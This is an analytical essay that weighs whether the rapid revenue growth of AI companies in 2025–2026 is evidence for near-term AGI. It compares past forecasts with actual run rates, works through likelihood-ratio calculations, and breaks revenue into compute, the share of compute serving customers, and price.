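Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over how likely what forecasters call a software-only singularity is. In this scenario, the stock of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AIs use it more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better AIs. The loop runs long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Without such a loop, progress depends much more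 on building chips and collecting data, and both take time.

Erdil expects substantial AI progress in the near term. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Someone who expects AI this capable would not be surprised to see AI companies sell a lot of it.

Erdil has also revised his timelines, each time to an earlier date. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, an account of an earlier debate with his then colleague Matthew Barnett, reports that he expected AI to drive substantial economic growth only after 30 to 35 years or more, because he thought agency, roughly the ability to pursue goals competently over time, was a much harder problem than specialised intelligence. In 2025 his median estimate for automating all remote work was about twenty years away.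 These are different milestones, so the difference between the dates doesn't show how much his timelines shortened.

Gradual automation can begin with fast revenue growth. The world pays roughly $20 trillion a year in wages for remote work. If developers received a tenth of the former wage cost of each task that AI took over, their combined run rate of $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 would correspond to 0.1% of remote work, and today's roughly $100 billion to 5%. Revenue could grow tenfold again, to $1 trillion, with people still doing half of the work.

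On these assumptions, AI's share rose fifty-fold in under three years and can rise only another twenty-fold. If that took until 2040, revenue would grow by an average of about 24% a year. The figure of a tenth is invented, and much of today's revenue comes from AI that helps people with tasks instead of taking them over. But the pattern of fast growth followed by slower growth doesn't depend on the exact number, because a share that starts close to zero can multiply very quickly at first and can't exceed 100%.

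Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the best arguments for what he calls responsible AI scepticism are objections to the predicted speed and scale of change, not to its direction. All the positions above fit that description, and none of them is a reason to expect AI to sell badly.

### Why the first sales come quickly

The most obvious reason is that AI revenue is starting from a small base. Combined revenue of about $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of the world economy, and even heavy users of AI spend little on it compared with what they spend on people. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, a newsletter that draws on figures from the research firm Exponential View, calculates that Uber's cap on AI spending would allow about $90 million a year for 5,000 engineers, or $18,000 each. The total is only 0.6% of the $14 billion Uber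 spends on staff. A company can double or triple spending of that size without changing how it operates.

AI developers' customers also already have the equipment they need. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with dial-up internet in the 1990s. A household first waited for computer prices to fall, gained some experience at work or at a friend's house, and then put up with a slow connection to a web that had few sites. Now anyone with a phone or a cloud account can use a new capability the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

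Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't concede much more, for reasons they gave in their original essay. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, quotes the passage and disputes it. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had adopted generative AI, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. But buying a computer was a serious expense and trying a chatbot costs almost nothing, so Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI might be spreading more slowly than computers did, after adjusting for price and hours of use. This is a good argument against measuring adoption by the number of users, but a weaker one against measuring it by revenue, which excludes everyone who never pays.

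Adoption tends to start where it is easiest, and for AI that has been software. Programmers work in text on a computer, can run code to see whether it works, and rarely need a regulator's permission to change their tools. Commenting on the rise in Anthropic's run rate from $9 billion to $47 billion in about five months, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) began by observing that AI coding agents really work. In medicine, by contrast, surveys cited by Narayanan and Kapoor found that 11% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on diagnoses in 2023, and about 12% did in 2024.

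The same unevenness appears among firms in general. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a US Census Bureau survey, found that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share was 50% to 60%. If the easiest customers come first, early sales growth will exaggerate how quickly the rest will follow. But the easiest customers would also come first if AGI were three years away.

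Finally, firms can spend money on a technology long before they reorganise around it. Electrification is the standard example, and the economist Paul Krugman credits it with helping economists predict the delayed payoff from computers. At first, many factory owners replaced a central steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the same layout. The large gains came decades later, when they put small motors on individual machines and arranged the floor to suit the work. But they were paying for motors and electricity from the start, so suppliers would have had strong revenue throughout.

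AI's customers seem to be at a similar point. In the Census survey, 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three business functions or fewer, and their workers mostly used it for writing, analysing documents and looking things up. Some may still be experimenting. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The State of AI, 2026* calls much of the income "honeymoon revenue", because many large customers were trying coding agents seriously for the first time and could stop paying at any time. Anthropic's revenue was still rising in the third quarter, so customers had not cut their spending overall by September, though this doesn't show whether they are making money from AI.

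The survey also gives a rough idea of where the growth came from. Firms expected the share using AI to rise from 18% to 22% within six months, a factor of 1.2. At the pace You and Bye measured for 2026, combined AI revenue grew by a factor of about 2.7 every six months. If the firms' expectation was right and American firms are typical customers, the average adopter's spending more than doubled in half a year. This is only an approximation, because consumers pay for AI too. It suggests that AI was spreading to new firms about as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and that revenue grew quickly because existing customers were buying far more.

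These mechanisms make fast revenue growth more likely if AGI is distant, which lowers the likelihood ratio towards 1. They don't make such growth evidence *for* slow change, because people who expect AGI by 2030 can point to the same small base and eager programmers.

### Two curves with very different ceilings

Even perfect knowledge of past revenue might not help much, because growth towards a low ceiling and growth towards a high one look almost identical at first. The simplest S-curve, the logistic curve, shows this. Let *K* be the ceiling, and let *t* be the number of years from today. If revenue is $100 billion today and would multiply by four every year in the absence of any ceiling, then

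revenue = *K* / (1 + (*K* / $100 billion − 1) × 4^(−*t*))

A ceiling of $1 trillion would suit a very successful but ordinary industry. A ceiling of $30 trillion exceeds all the wages now paid for remote work, so it is hard to imagine without something like AGI. The formula gives these figures:

| Years from today | Ceiling of $1 trillion | Ceiling of $30 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | $6.9 billion | $6.3 billion |
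| −1 | $27 billion | $25 billion |
| 0 | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 1 | $308 billion | $396 billion |
| 2 | $640 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| 3 | $877 billion | $5.3 trillion |
| 5 | $991 billion | $23 trillion |

In the past year revenue grew 3.7-fold on the lower curve and 4.0-fold on the higher one. Their figures for a year ago differ by 8%. Revenue that quadruples annually rises by that much in about three weeks, so a small error in the reported date of one leaked figure could produce one curve instead of the other. The curves are still fairly close a year from now, but they differ by a factor of 2.4 after two years and a factor of six after three.

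Suppose the reported figures for one and two years ago are typically off by about 20%. Even if both fell exactly on the higher curve, the likelihood ratio in its favour would be only about 1.2. That also assumes we know revenue would quadruple each year without a ceiling. In reality we would have to estimate that growth factor from the same data, and a curve with a $1 trillion ceiling and an underlying growth factor of 4.3 also passes through last year's $25 billion and today's $100 billion.

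AI revenue has not followed either curve. On a logistic curve, the annual growth multiple falls every year, slowly at first, but the combined multiple for OpenAI and Anthropic has risen since 2024. Stacked S-curves fit the revenue record better, and they make the final ceiling even harder to estimate.

### What would be too fast?

If the normal-technology view's case for slow change fits revenue growth of both 50% and 1,000% a year, then it has not predicted either, and its supporters can't claim the actual figure as a successful prediction.

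A vague prediction can also weaken the case for a view, even if the prediction isn't false. Suppose we sort possible growth rates into five bands, and someone who expects slow change says that all five fit that view equally well. That amounts to giving each band a 20% chance. If a rival gave a 50% chance to the band that occurred, the likelihood ratio is 2.5 in the rival's favor.

People can describe the same adoption in opposite ways. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concluded that people were adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a gathering of historians that people were adopting it in the most normal way imaginable, to the point of being boring. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological", which they consider a strength because they claim only that capabilities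 affect society through a long causal chain. But this also makes the thesis hard to test with sales figures.

Slow diffusion must still rule out some growth rates. If firms take decades to reorganise, then for the next few years AI companies can sell only what firms can use without reorganising, and that amount is limited.

Nobody on this side of the debate seems to have estimated the limit, but a crude estimate is possible. If the world has 30 million professional programmers and employers spend $18,000 a year on AI for each of them, the most Uber's cap allows, that comes to $540 billion a year. Most employers pay their programmers far less than Uber does, so a third of this, $180 billion, may be more realistic. Subscriptions for 500 million office workers at $20 a month would add $120 billion, for a total of between $300 billion and $660 billion a year.

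If combined revenue triples each year from its August 2026 level, it will reach $300 billion in the summer of 2027 and $660 billion in the spring of 2028. Someone who expects slow diffusion and accepts these assumptions should therefore expect growth to slow markedly by about then.

Patel's December 2025 forecast also implies a limit on revenue growth. It has revenue growing from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to between $200 billion and $900 billion at the start of 2030, which means multiplying by 1.6 to 2.3 each year. Revenue grew faster than that in the first eight months. To stay below $900 billion until 2030, it would now have to grow slightly less than twofold a year on average, which is possible but would be a sharp slowdown.

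My estimate of the limit depends most on spending per programmer, which could go far beyond Uber's cap.

If employers spent $50,000 a year on AI for each programmer, AI companies could earn $1.5 trillion a year from software development alone. But a firm that spent that much would probably also be rethinking how many programmers it needed and what they should do, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that kind of reorganisation to take decades.

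## How surprising was the growth of 2025 and 2026 under each view?

A limit on AI sales calculated in late 2026 is a weak test of the slow view, because the sales are already known by then. Forecasts made in advance are a better test. Nearly all of the many forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were too low. That alone doesn't favour short timelines, because if people who expected AGI soon were about as surprised as everyone else, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

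### Forecasts for 2025

The largest set of forecasts comes from a survey that AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Participants predicted several benchmark scores for the end of 2025, and the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's much smaller AI company (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, 2025). The median revenue forecast was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

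These people underestimated revenue by almost half, even though they expected fast AI progress. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected this by 2040.

The forecasts were too low partly because they started from an outdated figure. AI Digest told participants that the three companies had been earning $4.7 billion a year, but OpenAI's share of that dated from August 2024, and the correct total for December was about $6.4 billion. Many participants were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which closes less than a quarter of the gap between forecast and actual revenue.

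Participants were also overconfident. Of the 111 who gave a valid 80% range for revenue, only 57.7% had the true figure inside it, the lowest share for any of the seven questions with ranges. These forecasts were all about the same figure, so they aren't 111 independent tests of overconfidence, but the result does suggest that a sensible range for AI revenue should be wide.

Other forecasts from the time were similar. Nine people answered the same question on the forecasting site Metaculus in February 2025. Their median forecast was $18.2 billion, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from $13.8 billion to $26.2 billion (Metaculus, *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported*, 2025). Ajeya Cotra, who placed third of the 421 people in AI Digest's survey, predicted $17 billion. When she scored her forecasts in the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence,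 she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

Anthropic also underestimated its revenue. The Information reported in summer 2025 that the company's base case for the year was $2 billion and its optimistic case was $4 billion. It booked $4.585 billion.

The best forecast was a short-term extrapolation of past growth. In the second half of 2025, Epoch AI (2025) projected that if OpenAI's revenue kept growing 3.2-fold a year, its revenue run rate would pass $20 billion by December, which it did.

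To get a likelihood ratio for 2025, we would need to compare what people with short and long timelines predicted. Epoch AI makes that comparison for benchmark forecasts but not for revenue forecasts. On benchmarks, participants who expected human-level machines before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The overall median revenue forecast was $16 billion, so the half with short timelines is unlikely to have typically expected anything near $30 billion. The growth of 2025 surprised both groups, so it should have changed people's views on timelines only a little.

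### Forecasts for 2026

By January 2026 revenue had more than quadrupled in a year, but the companies still planned for much slower growth. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for roughly 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and that Anthropic projected fourfold growth or less. The Information puts Anthropic's projection at up to $18 billion of sales in 2026 and $55 billion in 2027. Anthropic had earlier set a lower goal of nearly tripling its run rate, according to an October 2025 Reuters report cited in PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026).

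Anthropic booked $33.3 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, almost twice its plan for the whole year. Its run rate in October was well above the sales it had planned for 2027.

Companies have reasons to plan cautiously, since investors react worse to a missed target than to a beaten one. Their leaders can also give higher forecasts in public. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports* (Ma, 2025) describes OpenAI's chief executive hinting at $100 billion in revenue by 2027, while the company's reported projections reached that figure in 2028 or 2029. Even so, the plans show that a company can be trying to build AGI and still expect its sales to grow by a modest multiple.

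Outside analysts were no closer. In February, SiliconANGLE (2026) projected 2026 revenue of almost $40 billion for OpenAI and $15 billion to $20 billion for Anthropic. The *Cerebral Valley conference AI anonymous survey* polled more than 300 attendees, most of them founders of AI companies. Their median forecast for OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2026 was $30 billion, but it was about $50 billion in November. Yet when asked when an expert committee would declare that AGI had arrived, respondents most often chose 2030. Expecting AGI soon evidently didn't lead respondents to expect unusual revenue first.

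Cotra's forecast for 2026 is the most useful, because she gave a full range in January. Her median for the three companies' combined run rate in December was $110 billion, with a 20% chance that it would be below $60 billion and a 20% chance that it would be above $300 billion. She described the median as a roughly fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance that it would outperform the best human expert in every field.

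The latest figures are $81 billion for Anthropic at the end of October and about $50 billion for OpenAI at the end of November, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). They total $131 billion, 4.4 times the $30 billion at the start of the year. The table compares this total with forecasts for the end of December. The forecasts start from run rates of $21 billion for OpenAI and $9 billion for Anthropic, and apply the growth that each company planned or that Epoch AI fitted. Those based on the companies' plans are only approximate, because the plans partly concern sales over the whole year.

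| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Combined run rate | Multiple of January's figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies' plans (OpenAI 2.2-fold, Anthropic 4-fold) | $82 billion | 2.7 |
| Cotra's median, including xAI | $110 billion | 3.6 |
| Past trends, with Anthropic's slower recent pace (3.4-fold and 7-fold) | $134 billion | 4.5 |
| Past trends since each company reached $1 billion (3.4-fold and 10-fold) | $161 billion | 5.4 |
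| Latest actual figures | $131 billion | 4.4 |

Simple extrapolation did best again. The result is only slightly above the middle of Cotra's range, so someone who shared her expectations in January had little reason to be surprised.

Growth was uneven over the year. In the spring, Semafor (2026) reported that OpenAI's run rate of around $25 billion implied growth of just 19% in 2026. The run rate then doubled by September and stayed level for two months, and EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections. OpenAI has beaten the budget it started the year with but missed a later, more ambitious one. Anyone who changed their timelines in April because of OpenAI's revenue would have had to reverse the change by the autumn.

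### Forecasts from short and long timelines

Revenue grew at least as fast as one short-timelines scenario required. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes a company whose AI speeds up the company's AI research until the AI far surpasses humans. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of the scenario, worked out how OpenAI could reach $100 billion in annual revenue by mid-2027, enough to pay for such an effort. To get there from about $8 billion in March 2025, revenue would have to grow 3.1-fold a year.

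In *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), FutureSearch's median forecast for OpenAI's revenue in mid-2027 was $39 billion, with an 80% range of $11 billion to $70 billion. OpenAI reached $39 billion around August 2026, nearly a year early. FutureSearch had considered growth this fast possible, but expected the top of its range to require AI agents that could replace people in customer service, software engineering and research.

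Dated revenue forecasts from people with long timelines are harder to find. Patel's December 2025 forecast comes closest, though his timelines were medium rather than long. It implies average growth of 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year until 2030. Growth usually slows, so he could reasonably have expected more than the average in the first year. For example, revenue would reach about $200 billion, the low end of his forecast, if it multiplied by 2.5, 1.6, 1.35 and 1.25 in successive years, and almost $900 billion, the high end, if it multiplied by 3.5, 2.5, 2 and 1.7. His forecast is therefore consistent with growth of 2.5- to 3.5-fold in 2026.

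A cautious forecaster could also have used the slowing rule from ICONIQ's data, in which the growth rate falls by a third to a half with each doubling of revenue. At the start of 2025, the two companies' combined revenue was $6.5 billion and had just grown 3.1-fold. A forecaster who applied the rule then would have predicted revenue of $17 billion to $18 billion a year later, followed by growth of only 1.8- to 2.1-fold in 2026.

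Someone who applied the same rule in January 2026, starting from the 4.7-fold growth of 2025, would have predicted growth of 3.6- to 4-fold in 2026. One year of new data doubled the forecast, even though the forecaster's theory and timelines stayed the same. So under the slow view, growth in 2026 could have looked very surprising or hardly surprising, depending on whether the forecast already took 2025 into account.

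### How rare is such growth?

The growth seems much more remarkable when compared with the history of other companies. You and Bye say it is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion of revenue to grow by over 100% a year. In April 2025 the journalist John Battelle cited the fastest-growing companies he could think of to cast doubt on OpenAI's plans. Google grew by more than 70% a year on its way to $21 billion, Facebook by almost 50% a year from $3.7 billion to over $26 billion, and Apple by 39% a year between 2003 and 2008. Battelle (2025) concluded that nobody had sustained growth like OpenAI's.

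According to The Decoder, Epoch AI found that only seven American companies in fifty years grew from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual sales within a decade. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years. If Anthropic's run rate rises another 25% and stays there, its sales will reach about $100 billion in 2027, up from less than $5 billion in 2025.

People have proposed three exceptions. During the pandemic, the video-call company Zoom briefly doubled its revenue in a quarter when its run rate was already above $1 billion. The vaccine maker Moderna grew 2.5-fold in a quarter from a run rate of $7 billion. Nvidia has kept doubling its revenue each year since passing $100 billion.

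Nvidia grew by selling chips for AI, so it isn't an independent case. Zoom and Moderna are independent, and both show that a sudden jump in demand can make a company grow explosively even if its technology isn't on the way to transforming the economy. Their growth then collapsed. One defender of the revenue argument replied that AI has had no equivalent of the pandemic, and that Anthropic grew by making its products better. That difference makes a collapse less likely. But the arrival of coding agents that work well enough to buy could also have caused a one-time jump in demand, as You and Bye acknowledge.

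ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, may be a better exception. FutureSearch calculates that ByteDance took six years to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion of revenue, finishing in 2023. That is an average of 115% a year across the whole range in which such growth is supposed to be almost unheard of. ByteDance mainly sells advertising. Epoch AI's list omits it because the list covers only American companies. FutureSearch's other examples suggest that companies have been making this climb in less and less time for decades. Microsoft took 28 years, Amazon 18, Google 14 and Facebook 11.

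AI revenue has still grown much faster than ByteDance's did, but this doesn't necessarily imply a very large likelihood ratio. The ratio would be 30 if, for example, only one ordinary company in a hundred could grow fourfold at this size and an AI company close to AGI had a 30% chance of doing so.

But a forecaster in January 2026 was looking at two companies whose combined revenue had just grown 3.1-fold and then 4.7-fold. Companies that have grown that quickly are far more likely than most large companies to grow quickly again, whether or not AGI is near. Judged by the history of other companies, the start of the AI boom was surprising, but its continuing for another year was much less so. We also can't use that history to estimate how likely the growth was *if* AGI is near, because it includes no cases in which AGI was near.

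### A worked likelihood ratio

We can make the comparison more exact by writing each view's forecast as a probability distribution. A lognormal distribution suits a growth multiple because it treats doubling and halving as equally large errors. In this distribution, the natural logarithm of the multiple follows a bell curve.

Let *x* be the observed multiple, *S* the median forecast on short timelines, *L* the median on long timelines, and σ the standard deviation of the logarithm, which measures how uncertain the forecasters are. If σ is the same for both views, the likelihood ratio in favour of short timelines is

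ratio = exp( [ (ln *x* − ln *L*)² − (ln *x* − ln *S*)² ] / 2σ² )

We use 4.5 as the observed multiple for 2026. This is slightly above the latest value of 4.4, because Anthropic's figure is a month older than OpenAI's and Anthropic has been growing. We also assume that people with short timelines had a median forecast of 4, close to Cotra's, and that σ is 0.5 for both views. Each view then gives an 80% chance that the multiple will be between about half and twice that view's median. The Metaculus forecasters' range for 2025 implies a σ of about this size.

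Now suppose people with long timelines expected 2.5-fold growth. The natural logarithms of the actual growth (4.5), the short-timelines forecast (4) and the long-timelines forecast (2.5) are 1.504, 1.386 and 0.916, so the long forecast was off by 0.588 and the short one by 0.118. Squaring these errors gives 0.346 and 0.014, a difference of 0.332. Dividing that by 2 × 0.5², which is 0.5, gives 0.663, and exp(0.663) is 1.9. The growth was therefore about twice as likely under the short view as under the long one.

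The table repeats the calculation for other long-timelines medians and other values of σ.

| Median forecast on long timelines | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5-fold | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2.5-fold | 6.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 1.8-fold | 98 | 5.2 | 1.9 |

With σ at 0.5, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to about 5 depending only on what the long view predicted. The latest multiple of 4.4 gives nearly the same ratios of 1.1, 1.9 and 4.9. If the combined run rate reaches $150 billion by the end of December, a fivefold rise, the ratios will be 1.2, 2.4 and 7.3.

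The right-hand column deserves more attention than the left because the forecasts for 2025 don't justify a σ of 0.3, which would have meant being 80% sure of the multiple to within a factor of about 1.5. Cotra's range was much wider: its lower half implies a σ of about 0.7 and its upper half about 1.2. When both views are that uncertain, the observed growth is only about twice as likely under the short-timelines view, even if the long-timelines forecast was 1.8-fold.

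The result also depends on the median forecast under short timelines. It makes almost no difference whether Cotra meant 3.6-fold or fivefold, because the outcome was between the two. But if people with short timelines had expected tenfold growth for the industry, the ratio against a long-timelines forecast of 2.5-fold would be 0.6, and the growth of 2026 would count slightly against them. Very high revenue therefore doesn't automatically favour whoever made the highest forecast. Larsen's tenfold trend was for Anthropic alone, so this example isn't a fair description of his forecast.

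For January 2026, a long-timelines median between 2.5-fold and 3.5-fold growth seems most reasonable. It fits Patel's forecast and is on the cautious side of what the slowing rule gives when started from 2025's growth. The likelihood ratio would then be between 1.1 and 1.9. Someone who really expected 1.8-fold growth should accept a larger ratio, but that ratio doesn't apply to people with long timelines who expected revenue to more than triple.

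### A bubble, an ordinary industry or AGI

People who doubt that AGI is near hold at least two different views, which arguments about revenue often treat as one. Some think AI is a bubble, in which customers are mostly experimenting and will stop paying when they find that it doesn't help them much. Others think it will become a very large but ordinary industry. The growth is much stronger evidence against the first view than the second.

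To see how much stronger, suppose someone at the start of 2026 gave the bubble a 20% chance, an ordinary industry 50% and AGI soon 30%. The median forecast is 1.2-fold growth for the bubble, since sales should have stalled on that view. It stays at 4-fold for AGI soon and is either 3.5-fold or 2.5-fold for an ordinary industry, with σ at 0.5 throughout. Growth of 4.5-fold then changes the probabilities as follows.

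| View | Before | After, if the ordinary view expected 3.5-fold | After, if the ordinary view expected 2.5-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passing bubble | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Large but ordinary industry | 50% | 60% | 46% |
| AGI soon | 30% | 40% | 53% |

If AGI is near, the growth was about 32 times as likely as it would be if AI were a bubble, but at most twice as likely as it would be if AI were an ordinary industry. In the middle column, the probability of AGI soon rises by about ten percentage points, mostly because the growth is evidence against a bubble. Ruling out the bubble and dividing its 20% proportionally between the other two views would by itself raise AGI soon from 30% to 37.5%.

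The ratio of 32 is probably too high, because the bell curve gives very little probability to results far from the median and a bubble doesn't have to burst in the forecast year. One pessimistic scenario, written when OpenAI was expected to take in about $12 billion in 2025, had OpenAI's revenue tripling every year until late 2025 or mid-2026, then levelling off between $20 billion and $36 billion after a crash. OpenAI has passed the top of that range, but someone who held this view would not have been surprised by fast growth in early 2026.

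Josh You went further in his comment on Schubert's essay. He said that, barring an enormous catastrophe or a global moratorium on AI, Anthropic's growth had ruled out the idea that language models were simply the next major technology after the internet and smartphones.

This is right as a claim about speed. AI revenue has grown several times faster than Google's did as it rose to $21 billion, and from a larger base. The claim is less certain if it is about size, because OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about an eighth of the roughly $1 trillion a year that the leading internet and smartphone companies take in. A technology can reach the size of the internet business in a third of the time and then stop growing. "Ruled out" is therefore too strong, although AI revenue growth would now have to slow sharply for You to be wrong.

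Even if You is right, his claim is mostly about how big an industry AI will be. An industry with $3 trillion of revenue would be larger than the internet and smartphones combined, but someone who expects AGI in 2050 could accept that AI will be that big by 2035. He also goes too far in judging that the growth strongly suggests transformative AI is imminent, because nothing in the January forecasts suggests that people who expected an ordinary industry were much more surprised than people who expected AGI.

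### What revenue adds to benchmark results

All these ratios assume that the forecaster has learned nothing else about AI since January. But most people who follow AI revenue also follow AI test scores, and better models can raise both. For example, The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links OpenAI's summer recovery partly to demand for its newer models. Someone who had already seen what those models could do should have expected some of the extra revenue.

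To see how the overlap works, suppose rapid technical progress in a given year has an 80% chance if AGI is near and a 50% chance if it isn't. Suppose also that, whether or not AGI is near, revenue has a 60% chance of growing very fast in a year of rapid progress and a 20% chance in other years.

Someone who sees only the revenue can work out how likely its growth was under each view. If AGI is near, the probability of very fast revenue growth is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. If it isn't, the probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. The likelihood ratio is 0.52 / 0.40 = 1.3.

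Someone who already knows that progress was rapid has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. Learning about the revenue doesn't change that ratio, because given rapid progress, the revenue has a 60% probability under both views. Multiplying 1.6 by 1.3 would be a mistake, since the revenue was evidence about AGI only because it was evidence of progress.

Real revenue probably overlaps with benchmarks less completely than this. AI Digest found that people's forecasts for most of the indicators in its survey were positively correlated, so someone who expected high scores on one test tended to be optimistic about other things too. But the actual results in 2025 differed from the forecasts by varying amounts. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research tasks, the median was 1.1 and the result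 was 1.13. Participants were somewhat too high on one of the other three benchmarks and too low on two, but their revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure.

These people would therefore have been badly wrong about sales even if they had known the benchmark results in advance. Epoch AI's review of the survey suggests that the usefulness of models had grown faster than people with either short or long timelines predicted. The review ends with the question of whether AI is an even bigger deal than its most bullish observers thought.

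The overlap between the evidence from revenue and from capabilities looks larger in 2026. In August, Cotra revisited her January forecasts in Planned Obsolescence (2026) and judged that AI was reaching her milestone tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. Revenue has also exceeded her median forecast. A forecaster who moved towards short timelines because of progress in mathematics and coding should therefore discount this year's revenue more heavily than last year's.

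Last year's revenue was new evidence, but it can support two different conclusions. Benchmarks may have failed to measure progress on the messy tasks that make up real jobs, in which case the extra revenue is a reason to shorten timelines. Or customers may have been willing to pay more than expected for models of a given ability. That would be a reason to raise one's estimate of how much money AI can make without being close to AGI, and to treat the next $100 billion in revenue as weaker evidence that AGI is near.

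## How much of the growth comes from better models?

An AI company can raise its revenue by building a better model, renting more computers, changing how it charges, or waiting while customers get used to what it already sells. Of these, only better models are much of a sign that AGI is getting closer, so revenue growth is evidence about timelines mainly to the extent that better models caused it.

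### Compute, share and price

AI companies earn most of their money by running models for customers, which takes computing power, or compute. They use the rest of their compute to train new models and do research. We can therefore split revenue into three factors:

revenue = total compute × share of compute that serves customers × revenue per unit of that compute

This is true by definition, because the last factor is simply revenue divided by the other two. When the factors grow, their multiples multiply.

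Anthropic's third-quarter revenue grew 12.3-fold in a year, according to figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The table shows how much revenue per unit of compute must have risen under various assumptions about the other two factors. The assumptions are illustrative, though threefold growth in compute is about what Kokotajlo expected for Anthropic in 2027.

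| Growth in total compute | Share serving customers | Implied growth in revenue per unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | unchanged | 4.1-fold |
| 3-fold | from 40% to 60% | 2.7-fold |
| 3-fold | from 40% to 80% | 2.0-fold |
| 5-fold | unchanged | 2.5-fold |
| 5-fold | from 40% to 60% | 1.6-fold |

All three factors can rise without any gain in capability. A company can buy compute with investors' money, well ahead of its sales. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, close to half of it on payments to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Extra compute brings in revenue only if customers are waiting to use it, but they may be waiting because their employers have just approved a tool that has worked for a year.

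Moving compute from research to serving customers increases a company's sales now and, if anything, delays its next model. This shift can't go on for long, since a company that already uses half of its compute for customers can at most double that share.

Revenue per unit of compute depends on prices and on how the company bills. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes a shift from subscriptions towards charging for usage, which caused some complaints about cost. A heavy user on a flat subscription takes up a lot of compute without paying more. If the same user starts paying for each request, revenue per unit goes up even though the model hasn't changed. Engineers can also raise revenue per unit by serving more requests on the same chips, which is technical progress but doesn't make the model more capable.

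Capability has no term of its own in the formula because it affects all three factors. A better model attracts investment, gives the company a reason to move compute from research to sales, and makes customers willing to pay more. We therefore can't use the formula to calculate what percentage of growth better models caused, but it does narrow the search to these three factors.

### What Anthropic's costs suggest

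Anthropic's costs are a rough proxy for its compute. We can calculate its total operating costs for each of the first three quarters of 2026 from the operating results Rijo gives for the first half, the second quarter and the third quarter. The third-quarter figure below excludes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme, and we assume that earlier quarters had no similar charge.

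| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating costs | Revenue per dollar of costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | $0.74 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | $1.09 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $15.5 billion | $1.09 |

Anthropic's revenue grew 2.4-fold between the first and second quarters, while its costs grew only 1.7-fold. Adding computers can't explain most of that revenue growth. Anthropic must have shifted compute to serving customers, left less of it idle or earned more from each unit. A sudden rise in demand for its coding agents would have encouraged all three.

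Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue and costs both rose by 47%. Its revenue was now growing largely because it was spending more. But $5.0 billion of its third-quarter costs went to compute rented at short notice, which Anthropic says is significantly more expensive than compute under its multi-year contracts. Its computing power therefore probably grew more slowly than its costs, and its revenue per unit of compute may still have risen somewhat.

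Costs also include salaries and other expenses, so these ratios are crude. But they suggest that the spring's growth is better evidence than the summer's that models became more useful.

### Kokotajlo's compute argument

Kokotajlo uses the same three factors to argue against extrapolating Anthropic's tenfold growth. If total compute only triples in a year and the share serving customers can't keep rising, tenfold revenue growth requires revenue per unit of compute to roughly triple. Kokotajlo thought this would have to happen in both 2027 and 2028, and that even tenfold growth in 2026 would require some increase in revenue per unit of compute.

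If compute triples every year for three years, it grows 27-fold. For revenue to grow a thousandfold over the same period, with the same share of compute serving customers, revenue per unit of compute must grow 37-fold. Better chips and software might let a unit of compute do more work, but competing companies tend to pass such savings on to customers. A company could probably charge 37 times as much for the same compute only if its models did far more valuable work.

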